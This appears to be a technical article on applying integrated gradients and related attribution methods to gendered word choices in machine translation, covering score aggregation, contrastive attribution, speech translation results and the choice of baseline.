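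Sarti and colleagues applied input-times-gradient to a Dutch translation of "The teacher loses her job" in which the model wrote *zijn* ("his"). For that pronoun, the masculine noun *leraar* in the prefix scored 0.13, while the English "teacher" scored only 0.03.

Each column of the table treats the prefix as given, so even with the prefix included, the table doesn't show that "she" may have produced *la*, which then produced *mecánica*. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this by linking the steps into a graph, so that an input also gets credit for its influence through earlier output. The graph was more faithful than the ordinary scores in all 40 comparisons on two models with about 8 billion parameters, by 11% on average. These tests involved deleting whole sentences from question-answering prompts, so they don't show whether the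 method would help with a single pronoun in a translation.

### The Inseq library and forced decoding

Inseq, the library by Sarti and colleagues, automates most of this work. It applies attribution methods, mostly from the Captum library, to models from Transformers, a widely used open-source library. The methods include IG, input-times-gradient, attention weights and occlusion, which removes or masks part of the input and measures how the output changes. Users can choose whether the prefix receives scores. They can also limit the calculation to part of the translation, which saves a lot of computation when only one article matters.

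By default, Inseq lets the model write a translation and then scores it token by token. If the user supplies a translation, Inseq instead feeds the model those tokens one at a time, which is called forced decoding. A researcher can use this to find which source words support *la* where the model would have written *el*. Both words would open the translation, so they have the same empty prefix and their columns are directly comparable. Later columns are not directly comparable because the prefixes differ.

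Sarti and colleagues caution that forced decoding has limits when the supplied text is very different from what the model would write. Changing one article in the model's own translation is a small intervention, but a human translation may contain a series of tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and its scores there may reveal little about its normal behaviour.

Inseq doesn't check whether the scores are faithful. Sarti and colleagues ask users to validate results case by case and advise against using the explanations in high-risk settings or showing them to a system's users.

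### When the prompt and the translation share one sequence

An encoder-decoder model takes the source and the prefix as separate inputs, so the researcher can easily blank the source and keep the prefix. In a decoder-only model, both are in one sequence with any instructions and worked examples, so the researcher has to decide which of these tokens start at the baseline.

If the whole prompt starts blank, nothing in the baseline input calls for Spanish, so much of the rise in the probability of *la* may be attributed to the instruction to translate into Spanish. This baseline can, however, show whether an instruction about gender had any effect. If only the source sentence starts blank, the instructions and examples are present along the whole path and receive no score, which suits a comparison between "she" and "mechanic". The same choice arises with instruction-following encoder-decoder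 models such as Flan-T5, because the instruction enters the encoder together with the source sentence.

In their 2025 study of neutral wording, Savoldi and colleagues used a long prompt of this kind. It contained a general instruction, translation rules, guidelines for neutral language, four worked examples and the source sentence. The model, Qwen 2.5 72B, first had to label the source as "gendered" or "neutral" and then translate it. The researchers analysed 4,000 outputs with AttnLRP, a method that passes the output's score backwards through the network, and counted how often each part of the prompt supplied one of the ten highest scores.

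For the translations, they left out the source tokens because these always scored highest and would have hidden differences between the other parts. That makes sense for a study of prompts, but it means the scores cannot show whether a pronoun in the source affected the translation. They also scored each translation as a whole, because neutral wording often changes several separate words and they found it hard to define which ones to score. They acknowledge that scoring the whole translation can dilute gender-specific effects, which usually concern only a few words.

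### Why the closed models are missing

Computing the gradients that IG needs requires access to the model's weights. The companies behind systems such as DeepL and GPT-5 don't release the weights, so outside researchers can't apply IG to those systems. Attanasio and colleagues measured gender bias in GPT-3.5 but left it out of their attribution analysis for this reason. Of the seven systems in their main comparison, GPT-3.5 relied most on stereotypes when translating into Spanish, with a ΔS of 48.5.

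Companies can apply IG to their own models, as Sundararajan and colleagues did with Google's translation system while working there. Outsiders can still use occlusion on a closed model by editing the source sentence and comparing the translations, and they can measure the effect more finely if the provider also reveals token probabilities.

### From a vector to one score per word

IG scores every number in a token's embedding, so each cell of the table begins as a long vector. How that vector is reduced to one number determines what the number means.

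The obvious method is to add up the numbers in the vector, keeping their signs. This preserves completeness, and it is why He and colleagues' table has negative scores. Many studies instead use the L2 norm, which squares the numbers, adds them up and takes the square root. A norm is never negative, so it cannot show whether a word pushed the model towards an output or away from it.

In the earlier example, "she" scored 3.5 for the feminine article and "mechanic" scored −1.5. Those inputs were single numbers, and the norm of a single number is just its size without the sign:

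| Method | "she" | "mechanic" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 3.5 | −1.5 | 2 |
| L2 norm | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| L2 norm, then L1 normalisation | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

The log-odds actually changed by 2, so using the norm breaks completeness. It also makes "mechanic" appear to support *la*, even though the word made *la* less likely.

L1 normalisation, in the last row, divides every score by the sum of the absolute scores in its column. This makes sentences of different lengths easier to compare, but it hides how much the source affected the output. Scores of 0.035 and 0.015 would also become 0.7 and 0.3, even though the source had hardly any effect. L1 normalisation of signed scores would keep their direction and give 0.7 and −0.3.

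With real embeddings, the norm also depends on how a token's score is spread over the vector's components. A total of 3.5 has a norm of 2.47 if the components are 1.75 and 1.75, but 5.22 if they are 5 and −1.5. A token with components of 2 and −2 has a signed sum of 0 but a norm of 2.83. This case is the best argument for the norm, because the output could be quite sensitive to a token whose signed sum is 0. The norm is therefore a reasonable measure of how strongly a token is involved, but it doesn't show which gender the token favours.

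If a word consists of several tokens, their scores must be combined. Adding up the signed scores again preserves completeness for the source side. Attanasio and colleagues instead compared the tokens at each position of the embedding and kept the score with the largest absolute value, so that 0.01, −0.3 and 0.1 became −0.3, whereas their sum is −0.19. They then took the L2 norm of the resulting vector, which removed the signs. They merged the tokens before taking the norm because they expected the scores at each position to carry more information than the norms.

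When a target word is split into several tokens, adding up their columns gives the IG scores for the whole word if the scores are computed for log-probabilities. A word's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so by the linearity axiom their IG scores also add up to the word's scores. Token probabilities are multiplied rather than added, so summing their IG scores does not give the scores for the word's probability.

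Sarti and colleagues also used the L2 norm when they tested IG on gendered pronouns. A high pronoun score in either study therefore shows that the pronoun was involved in the word choice, but not that "she" favoured the feminine form.

### How IG compares with similar methods on translation

Several other methods can fill the same table of source and target tokens:

| Method | How it scores a source word | What it requires |
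|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Removes or masks the word and measures how the output changes | Outputs only |
| Attention weights | Uses the weights with which the model combines information from different positions | Internal values |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Divides the output's score among the inputs of each layer, from the last layer back to the words; AttnLRP adapts this to attention layers | Weights and internal values |
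| ALTI+ | Uses attention to trace the contributions of source and prefix tokens through all the layers | Weights and internal values |
| Value zeroing | Blanks the content that a position passes on through attention and measures how much another position's representation changes | Weights and internal values |

Attention weights are easy to obtain, but they don't capture every way a source word can affect the output. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that in a recurrent network with attention, a word can also act through the network's memory. Transformers have a related problem because the encoder mixes information between positions before the decoder attends to them. The position of "mechanic" may therefore contain gender information from "she", and a high attention weight on that position wouldn't show where the gender came from. IG avoids this ambiguity because it attributes the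 output to the original embeddings.

Even so, attention did better than IG in a recent comparison. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, tested eight methods with a "teacher" and a "student". The teacher was a trained translation model, and the student was an untrained one that learned from 220,000 sentence pairs. For each sentence, the student also received the table of scores for the teacher's translation, which the researchers inserted into its attention mechanism. The more closely the student then reproduced the teacher's translations, the better they rated the attribution method. These are the BLEU scores for translation into English when they multiplied the student's attention scores by the table:

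| Scores given to the student | From German | From French | From Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 53.4 | 59.5 |
| Input-times-gradient | 66.5 | 62.2 | 72.6 |
| IG | 67.3 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
| Attention weights | 75.4 | 82.9 | 81.6 |
| Value zeroing | 74.2 | 83.0 | 82.8 |

IG clearly provided useful information. In a related test with human translations as the target, random scores made the student worse than no scores. But the ranking is a doubtful measure of faithfulness, because the student receives a table computed from the translation it has to produce. A method can therefore do well by leaking the answer in a form the student can easily use. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that the best methods were those whose highest scores another Transformer could most easily reproduce, and attention weights have an obvious advantage there.

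The ranking also depended on where they inserted the scores. The table above is for the encoder. When they inserted the scores in the part of the decoder that reads the source, with human French-to-English translations as the target, IG raised BLEU by 4.7 points and attention weights lowered it by 7.2. For Arabic, both lowered it by more than 11 points. They used the L2 norm for IG throughout because it worked better than averaging the signed scores, so the comparison doesn't measure how well signed IG scores show direction.

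This result doesn't directly contradict He and colleagues' finding that IG was better than attention, because they damaged the source and observed the same model's output. Their test comes closer to measuring what a model relies on. Neither study looked at gender, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues did not test occlusion, AttnLRP or ALTI+.

For decoder-only models, the closest recent evidence comes from tasks other than translation. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested attribution methods on Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They noticed that earlier tests could favor methods with higher average scores, because those methods kept more of the input. To correct for this, they made every method keep the same expected share of the words.

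One of Huang and Chan's measures tests whether the high-scoring words are enough to preserve the output. IG came within 0.01 of input-times-gradient on both models, and both methods beat random scores. The other measure tests how much the output changes without those words. On that measure, IG beat random scores on one model (0.864 against 0.779) and tied with them on the other (0.499 each). They computed IG with only 16 steps, the same number that Attanasio and colleagues used, so some of IG's weakness may come from the approximation.

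## Should the score explain the word, or the preference for one gender over the other?

Suppose a model translates "She works as a mechanic at the garage" into Spanish as *Trabaja como mecánica en el taller*. Neither *trabaja* ("works") nor *como* ("as") shows gender, so *mecánica* is the first word that does. To produce it, the model had to choose both a word for the occupation and its gender. An attribution score for the probability of *mecánica* mixes these two choices. "Garage" might score highly just because it makes any word for a mechanic more likely, including *mecánico*.

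Contrastive attribution instead explains the preference for one output over a named alternative, here *mecánica* over *mecánico*. Anything that supports both words equally cancels out. Yin and Neubig (2022) extended this idea to language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. In one of their examples, GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary scores are usually highest for the word just before the prediction, which here is "from", and "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing". But "dog" stood out when they contrasted "barking" with "crying", and "stop" stood out when they contrasted "barking" with "walking".

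They computed such scores by subtracting the model's output for the alternative from its output for the chosen word, then applying an ordinary attribution method to the difference. They used input-times-gradient, the gradient norm, and erasure, a form of occlusion that sets a token's embedding to zero. IG can explain the same difference, though they did not use it.

### What the contrast revealed about gendered pronouns

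Yin and Neubig tested the methods on pairs of English sentences such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". The name is the evidence for "herself", so a good explanation should rank it first. Their measure, mean reciprocal rank, is 1 if the evidence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

| Method | GPT-2, word alone | GPT-2, contrast | GPT-Neo, word alone | GPT-Neo, contrast |
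|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Erasure | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Random scores reached 0.72 and 0.76 because the sentences are short. The contrast helped all three methods on GPT-2 but made two of them slightly worse on GPT-Neo, so the case for it is weaker for gender than for the twelve grammatical patterns together, where it usually helped. Another concern is that the name's average score with contrastive input-times-gradient was slightly negative on both models, which would mean that "Katherine" counted against "herself". The test also assumes that the model relies on the grammatical evidence, which it may not.

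They also used ordinary Wikipedia text, where they compared words such as "he" with thousands of alternatives and grouped the alternatives that produced similar scores. "She", "her", "herself" and "hers" fell into one group, which suggests that GPT-2 uses similar context to choose "he" over each of them. Names such as "James" and words such as "his" favoured masculine pronouns. When GPT-2 wrote a pronoun of the wrong gender, a gender-neutral name, or a name or pronoun of the other gender, had often influenced the choice.

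In one of their examples, the model translated "I ordered a new vase and it arrived today" into French. Given the prefix *J'ai commandé un nouveau vase et*, it continued with *il* ("it", masculine). The English "vase" supported *il* whether or not they contrasted *il* with *elle* ("it", feminine). With the contrast, the French *nouveau vase* mattered too, which makes sense because the French words are masculine and the English ones have no gender.

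Contrast doesn't always change the explanation. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compared contrastive and non-contrastive explanations in text classification and found that they agreed closely, for both models and people. A likely reason is that a classifier has only a few labels, so evidence for one is largely evidence against the others. But a translation model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, most of which are unrelated to the mechanic's gender.

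### The contrastive score is a difference of two ordinary scores

Let F be *mecánica* and M be *mecánico*, and treat each as a single token. As with *la* and *el*, the ratio of their probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, z(F) and z(M). Taking logs gives

log p(F) − log p(M) = z(F) − z(M)

By the linearity axiom, IG's score for this difference is the score for z(F) minus the score for z(M), provided that the baseline, path and prefix are the same. With invented scores:

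| Source word | Score for *mecánica* | Score for *mecánico* | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "she" | 2.0 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| "mechanic" | 5.0 | 6.5 | −1.5 |
| "garage" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

"Mechanic" has the highest score for *mecánica*, but it pushes the choice towards the masculine. The first column alone doesn't show this.

Researchers who reduce each token's vector to its L2 norm must subtract the vectors before taking the norm. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a norm of 1, so subtracting the norms gives 0, while the norm of the difference between the vectors is 1.41.

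The difference also avoids a flaw in scores for a single logit. As *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out, adding the same function to every logit changes the gradient of each one but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Suppose a model raised every logit by 5 whenever "she" was present. Its translations would stay the same, but the score of "she" for the logit of *mecánica* would rise by 5. The contrastive score would not change, because the 5 is added to both logits and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

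A score for a probability already contains a contrast, but with the whole vocabulary. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) derives this for Grad-CAM, a method that highlights regions of an image, and the same identity holds for the gradient of a word's probability:

∇p(F) = p(F) × Σₖ p(k) × (∇z(F) − ∇z(k)), where k runs over all the other words

If *mecánica* has a probability of 0.60 and *mecánico* has 0.05, then *mecánico* has one eighth of the 0.40 shared by the other words, so it receives only one eighth of the weight in the comparison. The other seven eighths concern why the model preferred *mecánica* to unrelated words. The weights change with the probabilities along IG's path, but they need not concentrate on the masculine form.

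### Probability, difference, share or log-ratio?

Researchers can express the preference for *mecánica* in several ways, and the choice matters. Suppose that masking "garage" halves both probabilities and that masking "she" reverses the preference:

| Quantity | Full sentence | Without "garage" | Without "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(F) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| p(M) | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.55 |
| Difference, p(F) − p(M) | 0.55 | 0.275 | −0.45 |
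| Feminine share, p(F) / (p(F) + p(M)) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| Log-ratio, log(p(F) / p(M)) | 2.48 | 2.48 | −1.70 |

Masking "garage" lowers the difference by 0.275, over a quarter of the 1.00 drop from masking "she", even though "garage" has no effect on which gender is more likely. The share and the log-ratio stay the same when "garage" is masked and fall sharply when "she" is masked.

IG gives the same numbers if only one word starts at the baseline and the mask is that baseline. By completeness, the word's score then equals the total change, so "garage" gets 0.275 for the difference and 0 for the share or the log-ratio. When all the words start at the baseline, "garage" still gets 0 for the share and the log-ratio if it multiplies both probabilities by the same factor at every point on the path.

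The share and the log-ratio contain the same information, since the share equals 1 / (1 + exp(−log-ratio)), but near 0 and 1 the share barely changes even when the log-ratio changes a lot. In an example from *Forbidden Facts* (2023), going from 99% to 99.9999% takes an increase of 9.22 in the logit. For this reason, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments on a model's internal parts, recommends logit differences for exploratory work. They reveal partial effects, and a part that always adds the same amount to the difference looks equally important whatever the difference was before.

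The log-ratio has weaknesses too. If *mecánica* has a probability of one in a million and *mecánico* one in a billion, the log-ratio is 6.9, although the model would almost certainly write neither. The share doesn't show this either, so a study should also report p(F) + p(M). Small log-ratios can also be unreliable. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* that running a model at 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision can shift logit differences by up to about 0.5, and they analysed only differences above 1. Attanasio and colleagues used 8-bit precision in their study of gendered translation, so a contrastive version of that study would need a similar threshold.

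The choice of quantity also affects IG's rankings. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) used IG to explain the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the same tokens in answers to 120 questions. The resulting rankings of the prompt tokens had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62. Some of the disagreement may be numerical error, because the model switches between internal sub-networks along the path. In a related test on 60 of the questions, the sum of the IG scores differed from the change in the logit by a median of 47%, even with 200 steps.

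### A test on speech translation

The best evidence on the choice between difference and share comes from speech translation. *The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) studies models that translate English speech into French, Italian or Spanish text. When a speaker says "I was curious", an Italian translation needs *curiosa* or *curioso*, and the model may rely on the speaker's voice to choose. The French analysis covers 975 words that refer to the speaker, excluding articles.

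They divided each spectrogram, a picture of the sound's intensity at each pitch and moment, into 2,000 to 3,000 segments. They then masked random sets of segments 20,000 times and recorded how the probabilities of the two forms changed. The same maskings let them compute three maps of the important segments: one for the chosen word alone, one for the difference and one for the share, which they call the relative score.

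For French, the difference maps had a correlation of 0.93 with the maps for the word alone, while the relative maps had a correlation of 0.33 with them. Across the other models and languages, the correlations ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 for the difference maps and from 0.29 to 0.43 for the relative maps. The difference adds little when the model strongly prefers one form, because the other form's probability is too small to affect it much.

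A low correlation doesn't prove that the relative maps locate gender, since random maps would have an even lower one. Conti and colleagues therefore deleted the highest-scoring segments and measured two things:

- Coverage is the percentage of cases in which the model still writes either the masculine or the feminine form.
- The flip rate is the percentage of those remaining cases in which the model switches to the other gender.

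Deleting the top 2% of segments by the difference score cut coverage for French to below 20%, so the model mostly stopped producing the word in either gender. With the relative score, coverage stayed above 30% after 20% of the segments were deleted. Deleting the top 5% by the relative score changed more than 70% of the remaining feminine words to masculine, while the flip rate from masculine to feminine levelled off at around 30%. Italian and Spanish showed the same imbalance.

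Conti and colleagues suggest that a masculine default may explain the imbalance, because a form the model writes by default has no cue to delete. But a default would also make the high feminine figure harder to interpret. If the model falls back on the masculine whenever it loses useful sound, deleting badly chosen segments would flip feminine words too. Deleting the same number of random segments would show how much of the 70% comes from this. The imbalance was also much smaller in their models with another design, the Conformer. Flip rates in those models were mostly between 30% and 60% for both genders after 10% deletion. Those models often gave female speakers masculine forms even before any deletion.

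### What carries over to integrated gradients

Conti and colleagues use a perturbation-based method, with no gradients and no path from a baseline. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025), a later speech study, uses it the same way. So the correlations and flip rates don't show how well IG would do on speech or text.

The reason the difference score fails also applies to IG, because it concerns the quantity being explained, not the method. When p(M) is close to 0, p(F) − p(M) is nearly the same function as p(F), so IG gives nearly the same scores for both. The problem may be smaller for IG than for masking if the masculine form is more likely elsewhere on the path, but nobody seems to have measured this for gendered translation. The problem matters in practice because the built-in contrastive option in Inseq, the library by Sarti and colleagues, is a difference of probabilities. Users can define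 another quantity, such as the log-ratio, and apply IG to that.

Conti and colleagues did not test the log-ratio. It looks like the better choice for IG, because it doesn't flatten and its scores are simple differences of logit scores. For a method that averages over thousands of random masks, the share has the advantage of staying between 0 and 1, so a few masks that make both words extremely unlikely cannot dominate the average.

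Another lesson that carries over is that comparing the probabilities of two words can mislead when one word is the beginning of the other. In one Italian translation, the model wrote *studentessa* ("student", feminine) as *studente* followed by *ssa*. Multiplying the token probabilities gave 0.899 for the feminine word and 0.908 for the masculine *studente*, as if the two were about equally likely. But the 0.908 includes every case in which the model goes on to write *ssa*. When Conti and colleagues also required the word to end there, the probability of the masculine form fell to 0.004. They found fewer than ten such cases, so their averages hardly changed. But in a study of a single sentence, the error could hide a very strong preference. With IG, taking the contrast at the first token that differs avoids the problem.

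### Someone has to supply the alternative

A contrastive score depends on which alternative the researcher chooses. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) fixes both tokens before changing the input, because otherwise the strongest alternative could change partway through and the scores would cover different comparisons. For *mecánica*, the natural alternative is *mecánico*. In longer sentences, the articles, adjectives and pronouns also have to agree with the alternative. Hackenbuchner and colleagues wrote the opposite-gender German versions of their 60 sentences by hand, which would be slow for a large test set.

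Outside gender, a suitable alternative can be hard to find. Tan and colleagues looked for single-token contrasts that would explain language models' mistakes in instruction following, mathematics, coding and multi-step tasks. They required that replacing the wrong token would correct the model's output, and found a usable pair for only 17% to 41% of the failures. Masculine and feminine forms are much easier to pair, so the rate for gender should be far higher.

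Most studies of this kind compare only masculine (M) and feminine (F) forms. Conti and colleagues did so because of the labels in their data, and Hackenbuchner and colleagues because their model didn't produce gender-neutral translations. The mathematics also works with a neutral form (N). The scores for F over N minus the scores for M over N equal the scores for F over M, so one ordinary set of scores for each of the three forms is enough for every comparison.

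Neutral wording is harder to handle because it often changes more than one word. German can replace *Rentner* ("pensioner", masculine) with *Menschen in Rente* ("people in retirement"). The phrases first differ at *Rentner* and *Menschen*, but a contrast between those two words reflects every reason to write "people" instead of "pensioner", not only the avoidance of gender. Comparing the log-probabilities of the complete phrases would include the later words, but the scores would also reflect the phrases' different lengths and how common each one is.

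## How much do the scores depend on the baseline?

IG's scores divide up the change in output between the baseline and the real sentence, so a different baseline gives a different change to divide up. A word's score can therefore rise, fall or vanish even when the model and the sentence stay the same.

The toy model from earlier shows how large the effect can be. Its log-odds of *la* over *el* were

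L(p, o) = −1 + 3p − 2o + po

where p stood for "she" and o for "mechanic". With both cues blank in the baseline, the pronoun scored 3.5 and the occupation −1.5. Suppose the baseline is instead the same sentence with "he", represented by p = −1. "Mechanic" appears in both versions, so o is 1 along the whole path. The output rises from L(−1, 1) = −7 to L(1, 1) = 1, and the scores are

IG of the pronoun = (1 − (−1)) × ∫₀¹ (3 + 1) dα = 8

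IG of the occupation = (1 − 1) × ∫₀¹ (−2 + p) dα = 0

The table adds two more baselines, on the assumption that "they" has the same effect as a blank pronoun (p = 0):

| Baseline | L at the baseline | Pronoun | Occupation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues blank | −1 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 2 |
| "He", occupation blank | −4 | 7 | −2 | 5 |
| "They", "mechanic" kept | −3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| "He", "mechanic" kept | −7 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

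All four rows are correct. The top row divides up the change from a source with no cues to the real one. The bottom row gives the effect of replacing "he" with "she". "Mechanic" scores 0 there because it is the same in both sentences, but it still lowers the log-odds by 1 in the real sentence. So a claim that the pronoun matters more than the occupation means little without a stated baseline.

IG gives a score of 0 to any part of the input that is the same in the baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) demonstrates this on photographs. With a black image as the baseline, black pixels score 0 even when they belong to the killer whale that the model has recognised. With a baseline of another colour, pixels of that colour score 0 instead. The article also describes a hypothetical medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous.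 A researcher may take a baseline of 0 to mean missing information, but the model treats it as a measurement. A patient whose blood sugar is 0 therefore gets a score of 0 for it, although that level would be fatal.

### What can stand for a missing word?

Text has no obvious counterpart to a black image. These are the main candidates:

| Baseline | What takes the place of each word | Did the model see this in training? |
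|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | A point in the embedding space that belongs to no word | Normally not |
| Padding token | The filler that brings short sentences up to the length of longer ones | Yes, but models usually ignore those positions |
| Unknown-word token | A word outside the vocabulary | Rarely, because current models spell out unfamiliar words in pieces |
| Mask token | A hidden word that the model has to guess | Yes in models such as BERT, but not in most models that write from left to right |
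| End-of-sequence token | The end of the text | Yes, but not in a long row |
| Average embedding | A blend of the whole vocabulary | No |
| Swapped cue | "He" for "she", with the rest of the sentence unchanged | Yes, as ordinary text |

BERT, a model often used to classify text, learned by guessing words hidden behind a mask token. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) recommends that token as the baseline because training should have left it about equally close to every word, whereas an untrained padding token could happen to lie near a word with a specific meaning. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also prefer the mask, but because they suspect that training has changed the padding token. Whether it has may depend on the model, so it is safer to test both tokens.

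The mask token solves only part of the problem. BERT was trained on texts with a minority of their words masked, so a source made entirely of masks is still unlike its training data. IG also calculates most of its gradients at points between the mask and the real word, and no training text contains such mixtures.

Most current language models have no trained mask, because they are autoregressive, meaning that they learn to predict the next token from the ones before it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that such models never learn a representation of "no information at this position", so whatever a researcher puts there, the output partly reflects how the model extrapolates to strange input. Their alternative, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore texts with anywhere from none to all of the tokens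 masked. Their argument is a good reason not to call any baseline neutral in an ordinary language model. But they don't measure how much this extrapolation distorts IG scores, and they work for Guide Labs, which develops Steerling-8B. They compute their own input scores by masking one token and measuring the change in output, which also avoids IG's halfway points.

Flan-T5 and mT0, the models in the main study of IG and gendered translation, fall in between. Their early training replaced stretches of text with special gap tokens and had the models predict the missing text. But one gap token could replace several words, so a source with a gap token for every word would still be unusual input for these models.

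For models without a mask token, Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest zeros or padding. Wang and Atanasova used the end-of-sequence token for their four language models and called it neutral, but did not compare it with other baselines. It may not be neutral in translation, because a source made of such tokens could make the model more likely to end the translation at once. Part of the score for *la* would then reflect whether the model writes any word at all. Contrasting *la* with *el* removes most of this effect, because both articles continue the translation.

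An average embedding can also lean towards one gender. If the average in the toy model corresponded to p = −0.2 and o = 0, the pronoun would score 4.2 and the occupation −1.6.

Only the swapped cue gives an ordinary sentence at both ends of the path. Because only one word changes, its signed score is the difference between the two outputs, which a researcher can get without gradients by running the model twice. But swapping requires a cue that has an opposite. Turkish *o* has none, and "her" becomes "him" or "his" depending on the grammar. If the two versions split into different numbers of tokens, IG cannot pair up their embeddings.

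### Should the output at the baseline be zero?

Sundararajan and colleagues advised choosing a baseline at which the model's output is near zero, so that the scores account for nearly all of the output for the real input. Sinha Roy and Kundu measured the output for sequences made only of mask or padding tokens. For sequences of 25, 50 and 100 tokens, it was between 0.05 and 0.08 with masks and between 0.69 and 1.12 with padding. For a single token, it was about 1.4 with either. A baseline that gives near-zero output for a long sentence may therefore not do so for a short one.

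Such an output can be hard to obtain. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) point out that an object detector still draws boxes and assigns class scores on a completely black image. They consider it almost impossible to work backwards from a desired output to an input that would produce it, so they choose the baseline input first and accept whatever output the model gives.

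For gender, too, it is better to keep the blank source as the baseline and report the model's output for it, which directly measures the default. A model with a masculine default won't make *la* and *el* equally likely for a blank source. To force a log-odds of 0 in the toy model with the occupation blank, the baseline would need p = 1/3, or a third of a "she". The pronoun's score would then fall from 3.5 to 2.33 because the baseline would already contain some of the feminine evidence, and the default would no longer be visible.

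### How much the choice matters in practice

The most informative test is in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), because the researchers knew which words the right answer should contain. They inserted invented tokens into film reviews and Wikipedia comments and let those tokens decide the label. Depending on the dataset, the label was decided by a single token, by a token that counted only if another was present, or by the order of two tokens. They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older recurrent network, on a mixture of altered and original texts.

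The trained models correctly labelled at least 99.7% of new texts containing planted tokens, while models trained only on the original data correctly labelled 50%. The planted tokens must therefore have driven the trained models' predictions. Bastings and colleagues measured each ranking's precision, the share of its top places that went to planted tokens. They counted only the top place if the shortcut was a single token, and the top two otherwise.

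They tried IG in eight main configurations, explaining either the logit or the probability, with a baseline of zeros or of a special token, and with 100 or 1,000 steps. They also tested padding. These averages, calculated from their results, cover three datasets and three kinds of shortcut:

| Baseline | LSTM, logit | BERT, logit | BERT, probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
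| Unknown-word token (LSTM) or mask (BERT) | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Padding token | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

The baseline made little difference for the LSTM. On BERT, when IG explained the logit, it found on average nearly twice as many planted tokens with the mask as with padding, though padding sometimes did better. For single-token shortcuts, padding scored slightly higher than the mask on short film reviews (0.79 against 0.71) and far lower on long ones (0.28 against 0.99). Using ten times as many steps rarely helped, so numerical error is unlikely to be the cause of these differences.

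On BERT, IG with a zero baseline had exactly the same precision as input-times-gradient in all nine cases. This may be because BERT rescales each token's vector to a standard size before its first layer. If IG shrinks the complete vector towards zero, the rescaling undoes the change, and the output stays the same until the vector reaches zero. The gradients along the path then differ only in size, so averaging them gives the same ranking as input-times-gradient.

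The L2 norm of the plain gradient, which needs no baseline, had an average precision of 0.98 on BERT but only 0.61 on the LSTM. The norm has no sign, but the BERT result still suggests that IG's axioms don't guarantee better rankings.

Enguehard also found that the mask token worked much better than padding as a baseline for sentiment classifiers built on BERT and two related models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. One measure was comprehensiveness, the drop in the predicted label's probability after removing the 20% of words with the highest scores. A larger drop suggests that the model relied on the high-scoring words. Using the mask instead of padding raised IG's comprehensiveness in all nine combinations of model and dataset, for example from 0.235 to 0.345 for BERT on short reviews and from 0.186 to 0.534 for DistilBERT on long reviews.

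A later study found the reverse. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, applied IG to a RoBERTa model that measures how strongly a text expresses agency, or the pursuit of goals. They compared zero, mask, padding and average baselines on four sets of texts. The differences were small, but the mask baseline consistently scored worst on comprehensiveness. They chose the zero baseline, partly because it usually gave the lowest model output.

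Enguehard also tested RoBERTa, so the type of model alone cannot explain the disagreement. The tasks and the number of steps (50 versus 300) also differed. Later training may matter too, since Bastings and colleagues suggest that the mask can become a poor substitute for a word after a model is trained further on a task that never uses it. These results don't support a general rule that one token is best, and none of the models produced translations.

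### Tests that delete words need a baseline too

Comprehensiveness and similar measures involve deleting important inputs and recording how the output changes. Researchers have to choose how to delete an input, and that choice can determine which attribution method scores best.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can happen even in a linear model. IG, input-times-gradient and occlusion give the best possible ranking when the test replaces inputs with zeros, but the plain gradient does when the test adds random noise. For example, in the function 3a + 2b with a = 2 and b = 5, setting b to zero changes the output by 10 and setting a to zero changes it by 6, so b seems more important. Adding noise between 0 and 1 to b changes the output by 1 on average, while adding it to a changes the output by 1.5, so a seems more important.

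Picard and colleagues also compared more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs. The ranking of the methods changed substantially depending on what replaced the deleted pixels. Replacements that removed more information also tended to produce less familiar images, so a model's output may change because evidence was lost or because the image is unfamiliar. The reverse test, which starts with an empty image and adds the important pixels, gave steadier rankings, but 80% of its score came from images far from anything in the training data.

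A method has an advantage when its baseline matches the one in the test. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, a blurred image was an especially good baseline when the test deleted pixels by blurring them.

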